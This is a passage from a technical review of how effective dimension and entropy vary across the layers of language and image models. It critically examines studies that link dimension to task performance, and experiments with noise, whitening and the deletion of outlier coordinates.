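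The contrast between BERT and GPT-2 in the middle layers may therefore come more from the order of normalisation than from the direction of attention. The causal mask still helps to determine which token becomes long, but Sun and colleagues shrank the outliers 7-fold and 41-fold just by changing the normalisation in models that kept the causal mask and the next-token objective. ModernBERT would be a good test because it has open attention and normalises the input to each part. If its mid-layer entropy is high too, the causal mask probably matters more than the normalisation.

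### Changing the objective and the mask

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, trained 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion parameters. The main runs used 100 billion tokens of the same web text in the same order. Some models were trained to predict the next token with a causal mask, some to fill in masked words with bidirectional attention, and some to do first one and then the other. The comparison is well controlled, but the mask and the objective changed together, as they did in Ettin.

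Masked-word training gave better results on classifying texts and answering questions, while next-token training did at least as well at labelling individual tokens and learned faster at first. Every model could attend in both directions during fine-tuning, so the differences in scores reflect pretraining rather than the attention mask. Combining the two kinds of training gave the best results, and models that spent the first quarter of training on next-token prediction and the rest on masked words beat models trained only on masked words. The study compares the models by their task scores, not by effective dimension.

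After 22,000 further steps of masked-word training, or about 52 billion tokens, the causal model also overtook the bidirectional model that received the same extra training. Weller and colleagues found that 50 billion tokens of masked training did not close the gap for their converted models, but that was only a few percent of the original training, compared with about half in the experiment above. They also compared a converted model with a separately trained bidirectional one. Their Ettin pairs would be well suited to a direct comparison of effective dimension, but nobody appears to have published one.

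A temporary change of objective can have lasting effects on the early layers. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, adapted ModernBERT models to biomedical text. They used a causal mask and next-token prediction for most of the training, then returned to masked-word prediction for a short final phase. The models scored higher than with masked training alone, by 2.8 percentage points on French tasks with the smaller model and by 0.3 to 0.8 points on English ones. The gain disappeared when they froze layers 0 to 7 during the causal phase but remained when they froze layers 8 to 14.

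A comparison of the two models' layers using linear CKA, a similarity score, found that in layers 0 to 7 the causal phase had changed the representations over nine times as much as a change of random seed did. Averaged over all layers, the difference was modest (56.5% against 49.7%) because a new seed already changed the later layers a lot. CKA does not measure dimension. If it equals 1, the two centred clouds have the same normalised spectrum and so the same linear dimension, but if it is lower, their dimensions may or may not differ. The results therefore suggest looking for an effect of the mask on dimension in the first third of the network, but they do not show whether the mask would raise or lower it.

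Researchers can also make a model's attention bidirectional after causal training. In *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks*, Suganthan, Moiseev and colleagues (2025) did this while fine-tuning Google's Gemma 2. On GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 89.4 with bidirectional attention and 88.6 with the best causal set-up. The 9-billion-parameter model scored 90.9 and 90.4, respectively.

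The gap depended strongly on pooling. In the smaller model, open attention raised the score by 0.5 points when the last token represented the text, but by 4.9 points when the average of all tokens did. In a causal model, most of the averaged tokens carry information about only part of the text. Suganthan and colleagues report task scores, not effective dimension.

One experiment measured effective dimension while changing only the training objective, but both of its models were bidirectional. Boukhari (2026), in *Predict and Reconstruct*, trained two small encoders on Wikipedia. One learned only to fill in masked words, and the other also learned to predict the hidden states that a slowly updated copy of itself produced for missing stretches of text. Boukhari measured the effective rank of sentence vectors for up to 2,000 examples per task, normalising singular values rather than variances.

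| Task | Masked words only | With the added objective |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 364 | 384 |
| MRPC | 301 | 299 |
| MNLI | 391 | 406 |
| CoLA | 330 | 365 |
| STS-B | 372 | 390 |

These figures are for vectors formed by taking the maximum of each coordinate over all tokens. The added objective raised the effective rank by 4 to 11% on four tasks and lowered it slightly on MRPC, although the text reports a rise on all five. The models trained for only three passes through a fairly small corpus, and the results come from one run of each. The experiment is therefore modest evidence that the objective can change effective dimension while the mask stays the same.

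### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models are the largest bidirectional models available for comparison. They start from a sequence of masked positions and fill it in over several steps, attending in both directions. Like BERT, they are trained to recover masked tokens, but the masked share varies from none to all of the text. LLaDA-8B was trained this way from scratch, and its architecture is nearly identical to that of Llama-3.1-8B. Unlike BERT, it normalises the input to each attention and feed-forward block. Comparing it with Llama can therefore show what happens to the outliers when only the objective, attention mask and training data differ.

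*Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu, 2026) found a single dominant coordinate in LLaDA, up to five times as large as the next outlier. It was large at every position and persisted through the first half of the network. In Llama, the largest coordinate changed at almost every layer, and outliers occurred only at particular tokens or positions. LLaDA's outlier therefore resembles BERT's shared offset more than Llama's long first-token vector, but is much more dominant.

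If the offset is nearly constant across tokens, it should lower the uncentred entropy in the early layers and leave the centred entropy almost unchanged. Low uncentred entropy would then have different causes in LLaDA and Llama, and centring would distinguish them. Conzelmann and colleagues did not test this. They used the cosine similarity between a token's vectors at different layers and the spectra of the weight matrices, neither of which gives the effective dimension of the hidden states.

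The outlier also affects how to interpret similarity between layers. In *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026) found that consecutive layers of LLaDA had cosine similarities above 0.95 from layer 1 to layer 13, while Qwen2.5, an autoregressive model of similar size, had no such plateau. They take this as a sign that diffusion training gives each token a more global view of the text early on. But one very large coordinate that stays the same across layers would also keep the cosine high. When Conzelmann and colleagues set it to zero, much of LLaDA's similarity between layers disappeared, although its layers were still more alike than Llama's.

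Dream-7B is a diffusion model like LLaDA, but its developers started from the trained weights of Qwen2.5-7B. Both groups found that after diffusion training its similarity profile was still close to Qwen2.5's and very different from LLaDA's, which suggests that the starting weights matter a great deal. Touchent and de la Clergerie likewise found that a causal training phase has lasting effects. A converted model is therefore a poor substitute for one that was bidirectional from the start, and a dimension profile measured on Dream would probably reflect its earlier autoregressive training.

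Conzelmann and colleagues also trained a matched pair of models with 160 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, one autoregressive and one diffusion. They conclude that the diffusion objective causes the redundant early layers. But the diffusion model also uses bidirectional attention, which may have contributed. Training a model to predict masked words with causal attention would separate the effects of the objective and the attention, although the model would have to recover each word from only the text before it.

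## Correlations between dimension and downstream performance

Effective dimension could help in choosing which layer of Pythia to take text vectors from but not in choosing between Pythia and BERT, or the reverse. The layers of one network share its size, architecture and training data, while two models may differ in all three, and any of these differences could affect both dimension and task scores.

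### Middle layers for embeddings, late layers for generation

Skean and colleagues compared layers on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, a standard collection for testing text vectors. The tasks include classifying texts, grouping similar texts, re-ranking search results and judging how close two sentences are in meaning. The best middle layer beat the last by 2 to 16 percent, but that is the most a user could gain, because finding the best layer required the task scores. The highest of two dozen scores also tends to beat any one chosen in advance, even when the layers differ only by chance.

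Chance doesn't explain the whole gain, though. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues repeated the 32 tasks on more and larger autoregressive models, performance consistently peaked between 25 and 75% of the depth, where it was 10 to 20% higher than in the early and late layers. The best layer varies within this range, and Gwak and Jung (2025), in *Layer-Aware Embedding Fusion for LLMs in Text Classifications*, found that the most important layers vary with the dataset. The advantage of middle layers also doesn't extend to all networks. In the image models that Skean and colleagues tested, accuracy rose until the last layer in every model except the autoregressive AIM.

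For text generation, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues applied each model's output matrix to the hidden states of every layer, a technique called the logit lens, and computed the perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on encyclopedia text. Perplexity fell from over 10,000 in the early layers to between 10 and 25 at the last one. On four sets of multiple-choice questions, the larger models' accuracy stayed mostly flat until 40 to 60% of the depth and then rose sharply. But when they trained a linear classifier on each layer's hidden states for the same questions, its accuracy peaked at 25 to 75% of the depth and then declined.

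The logit lens probably exaggerates the difference. Training fits the output matrix to the last layer only, so the matrix can miss useful information that a middle layer holds in another form, and the linear classifiers suggest that it does. The direction of the result still makes sense, since an autoregressive model has to turn its last hidden state into a prediction of the next token, even if it loses other information in the process.

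Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues explain the contrast by arguing that embedding tasks benefit when the middle layers compress their representations and discard irrelevant detail, while generation needs the higher entropy that returns near the output. The fact that the best embedding layers fall in the compressed stage is weak evidence for this, because that stage runs from about 20 to 85% of the depth and would contain a randomly chosen layer about two times in three. The entropy in that stage also mostly reflects the large norm of the first token's representation.

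### The dimension peak as a boundary

Neighbour-based estimates peak in these same layers. Cheng and colleagues tested what the hidden states contain on either side of the peak by training a small classifier on each layer for each of several language tasks.

In two of the tasks, the classifier has to recover surface features of a sentence, either its length or the presence of particular words. Accuracy on length began to drop sharply at the start of the peak in dimensionality or shortly before it. Accuracy on word content fell after the first few layers and tended to recover after the peak, perhaps because the model was by then preparing to output a specific word. Three other tasks depend on grammar or meaning, and the classifier has to detect a malformed sentence, a word that makes no sense in its place, or two events in an implausible order. Accuracy on these generally reached its highest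 level during the peak and stayed there.

OPT-6.7B makes the link between dimension and performance more convincing, because its dimension peak starts late and its accuracy on the grammar and meaning tasks also levelled off later. If the link were only a matter of depth, both should have happened at about the same depth in OPT as in the other models.

Cheng and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on each layer for two practical tasks, classifying film reviews as positive or negative and detecting toxic comments. Accuracy again levelled off within the peak in dimensionality. They had located the peak using general text, so it carried over to data they had not used to find it.

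Accuracy stays high after the dimension peaks and declines, so an early layer and a late layer can have the same dimension but very different accuracy. The peak can help a user decide which early layers to skip, but not which of the remaining layers is best.

Valeriani and colleagues, by contrast, found that semantic information in protein and image models emerged in the low-dimensional stretch after the peak. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference partly to method. They used last tokens and trained classifiers, while Valeriani and colleagues averaged the tokens and used a nearest-neighbour classifier. A nearest-neighbour classifier needs points of the same class to lie close together, whereas a trained classifier only needs some direction that separates the classes. High dimension makes the classes easier to separate but may do little to bring points of the same class together.

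Dimension correlates more clearly, layer by layer, with how well a model's hidden states predict brain activity. Cheng and Antonello (2024) used each layer's hidden states to predict fMRI recordings of people listening to natural speech. Middle layers predicted the recordings best, and how well a layer predicted them corresponded strongly with its intrinsic dimension. Unlike the classifiers' accuracy, the quality of the brain predictions falls again in the late layers, so it follows dimension on both sides of the peak. Cheng and Antonello argue that the match comes from the way models build up meaning and not from next-word prediction, which improves towards the output. This is plausible, but any property that is strongest in the middle layers would correlate with the brain data in the same way.

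### Entropy and the scores of Pythia's layers

Skean and colleagues compared the task scores of Pythia-410M's layers with six measures that need no labels: prompt entropy, dataset entropy, curvature, and three invariance scores computed from pairs of misspelt copies of a prompt. Of the invariance scores, DiME estimates how much information the two copies' vectors share, InfoNCE is a loss that falls when a model can match each copy with its partner, and LiDAR is an effective rank that counts the directions in which prompts differ more than copies do.

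| Quantity | Distance correlation with task scores | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt entropy | 0.81 | -0.77 |
| Dataset entropy | 0.81 | -0.77 |
| DiME | 0.86 | -0.84 |
| LiDAR | 0.76 | -0.72 |
| InfoNCE | 0.84 | -0.80 |
| Curvature | 0.85 | -0.83 |

The sign of InfoNCE's correlation is uncertain because the caption to these figures describes it as positive. The other correlations are negative, so layers with lower entropy scored better.

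Distance correlation has no sign. It ranges from 0 for unrelated quantities to 1 for the strongest dependence, and it tends to be too high in small samples. Two unrelated, normally distributed quantities measured at 25 layers would typically have a distance correlation of about 0.35. The values in the table are well above that, but they are nearly the same for all six quantities. Curvature doesn't estimate dimension, yet it correlates slightly more strongly with the scores than either entropy does. All six quantities change smoothly with depth and reverse direction somewhere in the middle layers, as do the task scores, and any two curves of that shape correlate strongly.

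The negative correlation is the opposite of what people expected from earlier label-free scores. RankMe, which Quentin Garrido and colleagues proposed in 2023 for image models trained without labels, is the effective rank of a model's output vectors, computed from singular values. A higher rank is supposed to indicate better vectors. DiME and LiDAR were also meant to be higher for better representations, but in Pythia-410M the best layers had low values of both.

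One of Skean and colleagues' theorems points the same way as RankMe. For $N$ samples, it states

$$\ln N - \text{InfoNCE} \le I(X;Z) \le H(Z)$$

where $I(X;Z)$ is the mutual information between texts and their vectors, and $H(Z)$ is the entropy of the vectors, which they call analogous to dataset entropy. If the analogy held closely, low entropy would keep the loss high and so limit how well the vectors could tell texts apart. The bound therefore cannot explain why the layers with the lowest entropy did best.

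A better explanation is the large norm of the first token's vector, which makes prompt entropy collapse. It probably lowers dataset entropy too, because the average that represents each text includes this same vector, so all the texts share one large component. Both entropies would then be low in the layers where the first token's norm is large. These are the middle layers, where embedding scores are highest, possibly for reasons unrelated to the first token.

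Two further theorems in the same paper state that the highest possible prompt entropy implies a large dataset entropy, and the lowest possible a small one. But the proofs don't divide the eigenvalues by their sum, as the definition of matrix entropy requires. With that step included, the dataset entropy of $N$ texts is close to $\ln N$ in both cases, because the texts' average vectors have equal lengths and nearly perpendicular random directions.

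Other comparisons by Skean and colleagues show that low entropy does not always accompany good performance. They measured two versions of Llama 3 that the LLM2Vec method had adapted for embedding tasks. Although both adaptations aim to improve embeddings, the version trained without labels had higher prompt entropy than the original Llama 3, and the version with additional supervised training had lower entropy. Qwen2.5-Math, which has extra training in mathematics and step-by-step reasoning, had higher prompt entropy than plain Qwen2.5.

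Two of the image models are also exceptions, so an entropy valley is not enough to make the middle layers the best ones. AIMv2, a successor to AIM that also learns from text, has an entropy valley, but its middle layers are no better than its last. BEiT, which fills in masked patches, has a substantial mid-layer dip in dataset entropy, but its accuracy keeps rising through the last layer.

### Choosing a layer without labels

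A correlation across layers is useful if it can be used to choose a good layer for a task without labelled data. Skean and colleagues computed DiME, InfoNCE and dataset entropy for every layer on each task's texts and chose the layer with the lowest value. In Pythia-410M, choosing by DiME raised the average score by 3% compared with using the last layer. In a 2025 conference talk on the work, Skean said that choosing the layer with the lowest entropy gave a gain of 5 to 10%.

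These gains are real and require almost no extra computation, since one pass through the model yields the hidden states of every layer. But the last layer is a weak baseline. If most middle layers beat it, then a rule that always picks the layer at half depth would beat it too, so an entropy rule is worth using only if it does better than the half-depth rule. In the talk, Skean advised testing the layers between 20 and 70% of the depth, which already captures much of what the entropy minimum would reveal.

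The rule also applies only to some models. Skean restricted it to autoregressive transformers with good reason, since BERT's entropy hardly changes with depth and its minimum could fall at almost any layer. Even among autoregressive models, the rule should work poorly in those that never develop a long first token. RankMe's principle of preferring the highest rank would do even worse in Pythia-410M, where it would lead a user away from the best layers.

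### Better language models and their peaks

Cheng and colleagues asked whether the shape of a model's dimension profile across layers is related to how well the model predicts text. They computed the average surprisal, which is lower when a model predicts text better, for five models on each of three text collections. Across these 15 combinations, surprisal had a Spearman correlation of 0.65 with the relative depth at which the peak in dimension began (p = 0.01) and of -0.46 with the height of the peak (p = 0.09). Models with an earlier peak, and perhaps those with a higher one, tended to predict text better.

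One suggested explanation is that a model that finishes analyzing the text early has more layers left to refine its prediction. The five models are nearly the same size, so size cannot explain the result.

The p-values assume 15 independent points, but there are only five models, and each model's peak started at nearly the same layer on all three collections. The effective sample size for the correlation with the start of the peak is therefore closer to five. With five points, a Spearman correlation can be 0.6 (p = 0.35) or 0.7 (p = 0.23), but not 0.65. OPT, the oldest model of the group, has by far the latest peak and could produce much of the correlation by itself.

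A second weakness of the correlation with peak height is that it partly reflects differences between texts rather than between models. The peaks were lower on BookCorpus, which is probably the collection least like the training data. If the models also predicted BookCorpus worst, as one would expect, the correlation would be negative even if all five models were equally good.

In 2024, Lai Wei and colleagues proposed Diff-eRank, a label-free score for comparing language models. The score is the effective rank of an untrained copy's hidden states minus that of the trained model's, so a higher score means that training removed more dimensions. They found that the score rises with model size and follows loss and accuracy. But larger models in a family nearly always predict text better, so any quantity that changes steadily with size will also follow accuracy. A useful test would compare models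 of the same size, as Cheng and colleagues did, but would include many more than five.

Comparisons between the two kinds of model are even less informative. Kowsher and colleagues' *FlowNIB* reports 84.73% accuracy for its best bidirectional model and 76.55% for its best autoregressive one. An earlier version of the paper also reported higher participation ratios in the bidirectional models, so accuracy and dimension appear to be correlated. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of dimension, because every other property that differs between the two groups also correlates with accuracy across them. Suganthan and colleagues raised Gemma 2's language-understanding score by less than one point when they made its attention bidirectional. The tasks differ, but this suggests that most of the eight-point gap in *FlowNIB* comes from differences other than attention direction.

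### Eight fine-tuned encoders

The strongest correlation in this literature comes from Yadav's eight bidirectional models, fine-tuned on SST-2 film reviews. Their accuracy ranged from 83.5% to 95.3% and correlated at -0.96 with the last layer's participation ratio, so models with lower dimension tended to be more accurate.

Model size correlates with accuracy at 0.85, and the larger models also had lower participation ratios. Yadav controlled for size by regressing accuracy and participation ratio on the logarithm of the parameter count and correlating the residuals. This partial correlation was still -0.90, which is statistically significant even with eight models. The log-ratio of the last layer's participation ratio to the first layer's was a much weaker predictor, with a correlation of -0.60. Yadav lists all the correlations as significant at the 1% level, but with eight models the p-value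 for this one is about 0.12.

Size is a smaller problem than the models' earlier training on SST-2 labels. Yadav calls effective dimension an unsupervised measure because its formula uses no labels, but a model that has learned from labels to separate two classes will have both high accuracy and a participation ratio close to 1.

Accuracy and dimension can be correlated without either causing the other. Suppose two classes of equal size are centred at $+a$ and $-a$ along one axis, and the points in each class have variance 1 in each of ten directions. The total variance is then $a^2+1$ along that axis and 1 in the other nine directions. At $a=1$, the best classifier is 84% accurate and the participation ratio is 9.3. At $a=2$, accuracy is 97.7% and the ratio is 5.8. Both change because the classes move apart. The correlation of -0.96 therefore describes how thoroughly each model learned SST-2,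 and it can't be used to predict how well a pretrained model will do on a new task.

A second test on MNLI, with three classes and only four models, also found a negative correlation. Yadav reports -0.94, although the four printed pairs of values give -0.99.

### Fifty-two image models and the opposite sign

Yadav found the reverse in 52 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, where models with a higher last-layer participation ratio were more accurate. After controlling for size, the correlation was 0.75 with hidden states from CIFAR-10 images and 0.67 with those from ImageNet images. Eleven smaller networks that Yadav trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 show the same pattern. Their accuracy ranged from 84.0 to 95.3% and their participation ratio from 1.9 to 4.2, and the correlation between the printed values is 0.98.

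The number of classes could explain why the participation ratio correlates negatively with performance on SST-2 but positively on CIFAR-10. As a network learns to separate $K$ classes, the ratio approaches $K-1$, which is 1 for SST-2, 2 for MNLI, 9 for CIFAR-10 and 999 for ImageNet. All eight models on SST-2 have ratios above this limit, so better models have lower ratios, while the eleven networks on CIFAR-10 are below it and their ratios rise with performance.

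The number of classes can't be the full explanation, because the participation ratio also depends on the details of training. Yadav lists one ResNet18 with an accuracy of 94.4% and a ratio of 4.1, and elsewhere another with an accuracy of 86.8% and a ratio of 9.8. The less accurate network had the higher ratio, contrary to the trend across the eleven. The explanation by number of classes is a reasonable guess, but the data do not settle whether it is right.

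More accurate image models also had more negative log-ratios of last-layer to first-layer participation ratio, with partial correlations of about -0.7. But accuracy correlated positively with the last-layer participation ratio, so the more accurate models must also have a much higher participation ratio in the first layer. The log-ratio may therefore mostly reflect how different architectures process the raw image at the start, not how much the network compresses it later.

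### A ratio correlated with its own numerator

Yadav extended the argument to 15 autoregressive models but did not measure their accuracy. The reported correlation of 0.69 (p = 0.004) is between the log-ratio and the last layer's participation ratio, which is the numerator of that ratio. The two would therefore be correlated even if dimension were unrelated to quality.

The size of this built-in correlation is easy to work out. Let $s_L$ and $s_1$ be the standard deviations, across models, of the logarithms of the last-layer and first-layer dimensions. If the two layers are completely unrelated, the correlation between the log-ratio and the logarithm of the last-layer dimension is

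$$r = \frac{s_L}{\sqrt{s_L^2 + s_1^2}}$$

With equal spreads, the formula gives 0.71, almost exactly the figure that Yadav reports. The correlation computed from the printed table is higher, at 0.93, or 0.96 if the last-layer dimension is also on a logarithmic scale. Unrelated layers would again produce this result, because the first-layer dimensions vary little across the 15 models. With $s_1$ at about 0.19 and $s_L$ at about 0.63, the formula gives 0.96.

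The 15 models provide little evidence that a higher last-layer dimension means a better model. OPT-125M, one of the smallest, has the highest participation ratio, almost twice that of OPT-1.3B. GPT-2 XL, the largest and most capable model in its family, has the lowest.

Yadav nevertheless proposes that the absolute size of the log-ratio tracks quality in both kinds of model, citing correlations of 0.72 for encoders and 0.69 for decoders. The decoder figure involves no measure of quality. For the eight language encoders on SST-2, the log-ratio is always negative, so taking its absolute value only flips the sign, and the correlation with accuracy is 0.60. The paper reports 0.72 as the partial correlation for the image classifiers.

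### When the sign is positive, negative or absent

| Comparison | Measure | Relation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Layers of Pythia-410M on 32 embedding tasks (Skean and colleagues) | matrix entropy | negative |
| Layers predicting brain recordings (Cheng and Antonello) | intrinsic dimension | positive |
| Layers in language tasks (Cheng and colleagues) | GRIDE | accuracy levels off at the peak, then no relation |
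| Five models predicting text (Cheng and colleagues) | height of the GRIDE peak | weakly positive |
| Eight fine-tuned encoders, two classes (Yadav) | last-layer participation ratio | negative |
| 52 image classifiers, 1,000 classes (Yadav) | last-layer participation ratio | positive |
| 15 autoregressive models (Yadav) | log-ratio of last to first layer | not tested |

Across layers, the sign of the correlation between dimension and performance depends mainly on the measure of dimension. Pythia's middle layers produce the best embeddings and have low matrix entropy but high neighbour-based dimension, so embedding quality correlates negatively with matrix entropy and positively with neighbour-based dimension. Neither correlation shows whether high or low dimension is good for a representation. Using a centred measure and excluding first tokens from the point clouds would remove the conflict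 and probably give a positive correlation, because such measures also peak in the middle layers.

The relation between dimension and performance should weaken or disappear in three situations. In BERT, entropy varies too little across layers for any of them to stand out. Past the dimension peak, accuracy on simple classification tasks stays level while dimension falls. In generation, performance keeps improving through the peak and valley in dimension and on to the output.

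For fine-tuned models, the sign of the correlation probably depends on the number of classes, and a user who has labels for fine-tuning can measure accuracy directly. Choosing among pretrained language models of similar size without labels matters most in practice and is still an open problem. The only direct evidence comes from the five models that Cheng and colleagues compared, and it covers only next-token prediction. For choosing a layer, testing a few layers between 25 and 75% of the depth on a small labelled sample is safer than using any of these scores. When no labels exist, the entropy minimum is a reasonable fallback for autoregressive models.

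## Experiments that change dimension and record performance

Correlations can't show whether a layer's effective dimension causes it to perform well on a task, so some researchers have changed the geometry of the vectors directly and compared task scores before and after. It is hard to change the dimension without changing anything else. Enlarging a single coordinate can bring the participation ratio close to 1, but a linear classifier that shrinks its weight for that coordinate by the same factor makes exactly the same predictions. A change in linear dimension therefore matters only if the method applied to the vectors does not adapt to it, as with cosine similarity, or adapts badly, as with a classifier trained on little data.

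### Noise and projection in image classifiers

Yadav trained three image classifiers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and, at test time, added Gaussian noise to the penultimate layer, whose output feeds the final linear classifier. The table gives the results at the highest noise level, a standard deviation of 0.6.

| Model | Accuracy without noise | Participation ratio, without → with noise | Change in accuracy (points) |
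|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 86.8% | 9.8 → 229 | -1.5 |
| ResNet34 | 85.9% | 9.2 → 226 | -1.7 |
| DenseNet121 | 88.4% | 10.0 → 676 | -75.7 |

Yadav concludes that raising the dimension causes the loss of accuracy, and reports a correlation of -0.94 between the two changes over 21 measurements. But the noise damages the signal as well as raising the dimension. If the clean vectors have total variance $T$ and a sum of squared eigenvalues $S$, independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ coordinates gives

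$$\text{PR} = \frac{(T + d\sigma^2)^2}{S + 2\sigma^2 T + d\sigma^4}$$

Ten directions with a variance of 3.4 each approximate ResNet18's 512-dimensional layer well. With this approximation, the formula predicts participation ratios of 13, 51, 159 and 231 at noise levels of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, close to the 13, 56, 167 and 229 that Yadav measured. At the highest noise level, the noise variance in each direction is 0.36, about a tenth of the signal's 3.4, so the classifier still works. But the total noise variance over all 512 directions is more than five times the signal's, which raises the participation ratio.

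Most of the rise in dimension therefore comes from directions that the classifier barely uses, while the loss of accuracy comes from noise in the few it uses. A linear classifier with ten classes uses at most ten directions. In the example, adding noise only to the other 502 would raise the participation ratio to about 255 without changing any predictions, while adding it only to the ten would lower accuracy and leave the ratio at 10.

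Yadav's results with other kinds of noise also suggest that dimension doesn't determine the loss of accuracy. In ResNet18, uniform noise and dropout (setting random values to zero) both raised the participation ratio to about 51, but dropout lowered accuracy by 0.86 points and uniform noise by 0.43. DenseNet121's collapse is harder to explain. Yadav attributes it to the network's many skip connections, which spread small disturbances, but noise added at the penultimate layer passes only through the final classifier.

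The opposite intervention projected the same layer onto its top principal components. ResNet18 lost at most 0.04 points with 16 components and at most 0.15 points with nine, but about 3 points with eight. We would expect this sharp drop below nine if the ten classes form equally spaced clusters, which span nine directions.

Projecting onto 16 components lowered the participation ratio only from 9.8 to 8.8 and did not improve accuracy. This shows that the network can do without its low-variance directions, but it does not support Yadav's claims that the projection improves the geometry and that the two experiments prove causation in both directions.

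### Whitening

Whitening maximizes the linear dimension of a set of vectors. It subtracts the mean, rotates the vectors onto their principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation. Every direction then has a variance of 1, so the centred participation ratio and effective rank of BERT-base vectors both become 768. The true intrinsic dimension does not change, because the transformation is linear and invertible as long as every direction has some variance.

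Researchers first applied whitening to sentence similarity. In *WhiteningBERT*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2021) averaged the token vectors from the first and last layers to get each sentence vector. They then computed the cosine similarity of sentence pairs and the rank correlation of these similarities with human ratings on seven datasets. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT, and LaBSE is a BERT-style model that also learned to match translated sentences.

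| Model | Seven-dataset average, before → after | SICK dataset, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 62.97 → 67.76 | 63.75 → 60.28 |
| RoBERTa-base | 59.53 → 67.72 | 60.75 → 59.56 |
| DistilBERT | 64.12 → 68.30 | 63.84 → 58.31 |
| LaBSE | 71.56 → 71.71 | 68.36 → 63.27 |

Whitening raised the average score of every model, though hardly at all for LaBSE, and lowered the SICK score of all four. The choice of vector mattered more than whitening. BERT scored 33.47 with the first token's vector from the last layer and 55.96 with the average of all that layer's token vectors.

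Some of the gain may be unrelated to dimension, because whitening includes centring, which changes cosine similarities but not the centred participation ratio. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, tested centring alone on similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs. It brought substantial gains in most layers of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, a model that learns to predict tokens in random orders. It failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates have such high variance that they still determine the similarities.

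Whitening lowers classification accuracy. Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024), in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, trained linear classifiers on sentence vectors from eight models, with and without whitening. The average score over seven datasets fell for every model, from 79.5 to 76.3 for BERT and from 81.5 to 66.2 for LLaMA. They found that the loss grows with the ambient dimension, which is 768 for BERT and 4,096 for LLaMA. Their figures also show that it generally grows as the number of sentences falls:

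| Dataset | Sentences | Change for BERT | Change for LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 10,664 | -2.2 | -11.2 |
| MPQA | 10,608 | -2.2 | -10.5 |
| SUBJ | 10,002 | -2.0 | -9.9 |
| SST-F | 8,544 | -4.3 | -11.6 |
| TREC | 5,956 | -3.0 | -29.5 |
| CR | 3,777 | -4.0 | -29.6 |
| MRPC | 1,513 | -5.2 | -5.1 |

This pattern points to overfitting. Whitening gives a direction that contains mostly noise the same weight as one that separates the classes, and a classifier with few examples can't tell them apart. The extreme case is a dataset with fewer sentences than dimensions, such as CR for LLaMA. Whitening the whole dataset then puts every sentence at exactly the same distance from every other, which erases all information about which sentences are similar. (LLaMA's loss on MRPC is small only because its score fell to 67%, roughly what a classifier would get by always giving the more common answer.)

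Recent work limits the damage by whitening only partially. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) adds a small constant to every eigenvalue before dividing, which keeps low-variance directions from growing too much. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) whitened Llama-2-7B vectors and kept between 128 and all 4,096 components. Performance peaked at 768, which equalises the high-variance directions and discards the rest.

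Forooghi and colleagues found that whitening improved results on sentence similarity for both BERT and LLaMA, but not for models already trained to produce sentence vectors, such as SimCSE. SimCSE trains BERT to pull matching sentences together and push others apart. Training on sentence pairs therefore seems to matter more than whether a model is bidirectional. Whitening can still help sentence-vector models when it is part of their training. *Whitening-based Contrastive Learning of Sentence Embeddings* (2023) reports gains over SimCSE of 2.5 points for BERT-base and 1.6 for BERT-large on sentence similarity.

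Results on other tasks since 2025 are mixed. *Generative Giants, Retrieval Weaklings* (2025) found that a whitening-type correction consistently improved retrieval with models that handle both text and images. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) found that whitening word vectors lowered their agreement with human ratings of the words on semantic scales. Its explanation is that people's judgements on different scales overlap, and whitening removes that overlap from the vectors.

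### Deleting the dominant coordinates

A coordinate can dominate cosine similarity without mattering much to the model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel removed the coordinates that contributed most to the cosine similarity of random words. In the last layer of GPT-2, removing three coordinates left similarities that explained only 23% of the variance in the original ones, but setting the same coordinates to zero hardly changed the model's next-token predictions. XLNet behaved the same way. In BERT, the difference between the effect on similarity and the effect on predictions was smaller.

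On word similarity, deleting the top seven principal components left the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 with poor scores. Rescaling each coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1 worked better, and the late layers then agreed with human ratings at least as well as the middle layers. The advantage of middle layers in similarity tasks may therefore come partly from using cosine similarity on vectors with a few dominant coordinates.

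Deletion does far more harm when it happens throughout the network. The *BERT Busters* experiments set coordinates 308 and 381 of BERT-base to zero after every layer by zeroing 48 normalisation weights. The table shows how scores on five language-understanding tasks changed when the deletion came after or before fine-tuning.

| Task | Full model | Deleted after fine-tuning | Deleted before fine-tuning |
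|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B (sentence similarity) | 88.8 | -44.1 | -1.6 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 56.8 | -32.3 | -2.9 |
| MNLI (logical inference) | 84.1 | -27.9 | -1.4 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 92.5 | -20.8 | -1.7 |
| RTE (logical inference) | 61.7 | -10.0 | -0.7 |

Deleting two random coordinates after fine-tuning changed these scores by at most half a point. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) replicated the damage over five fine-tuning runs. Scores recovered almost completely when the two outlier coordinates were deleted before fine-tuning, which suggests that the coordinates hold little that the model can't represent elsewhere, but that a trained model's other weights depend on them. Deleting them in the last layer alone did little harm, which fits this explanation. The deletion that damaged the model also made its vectors more evenly spread, or more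 isotropic.

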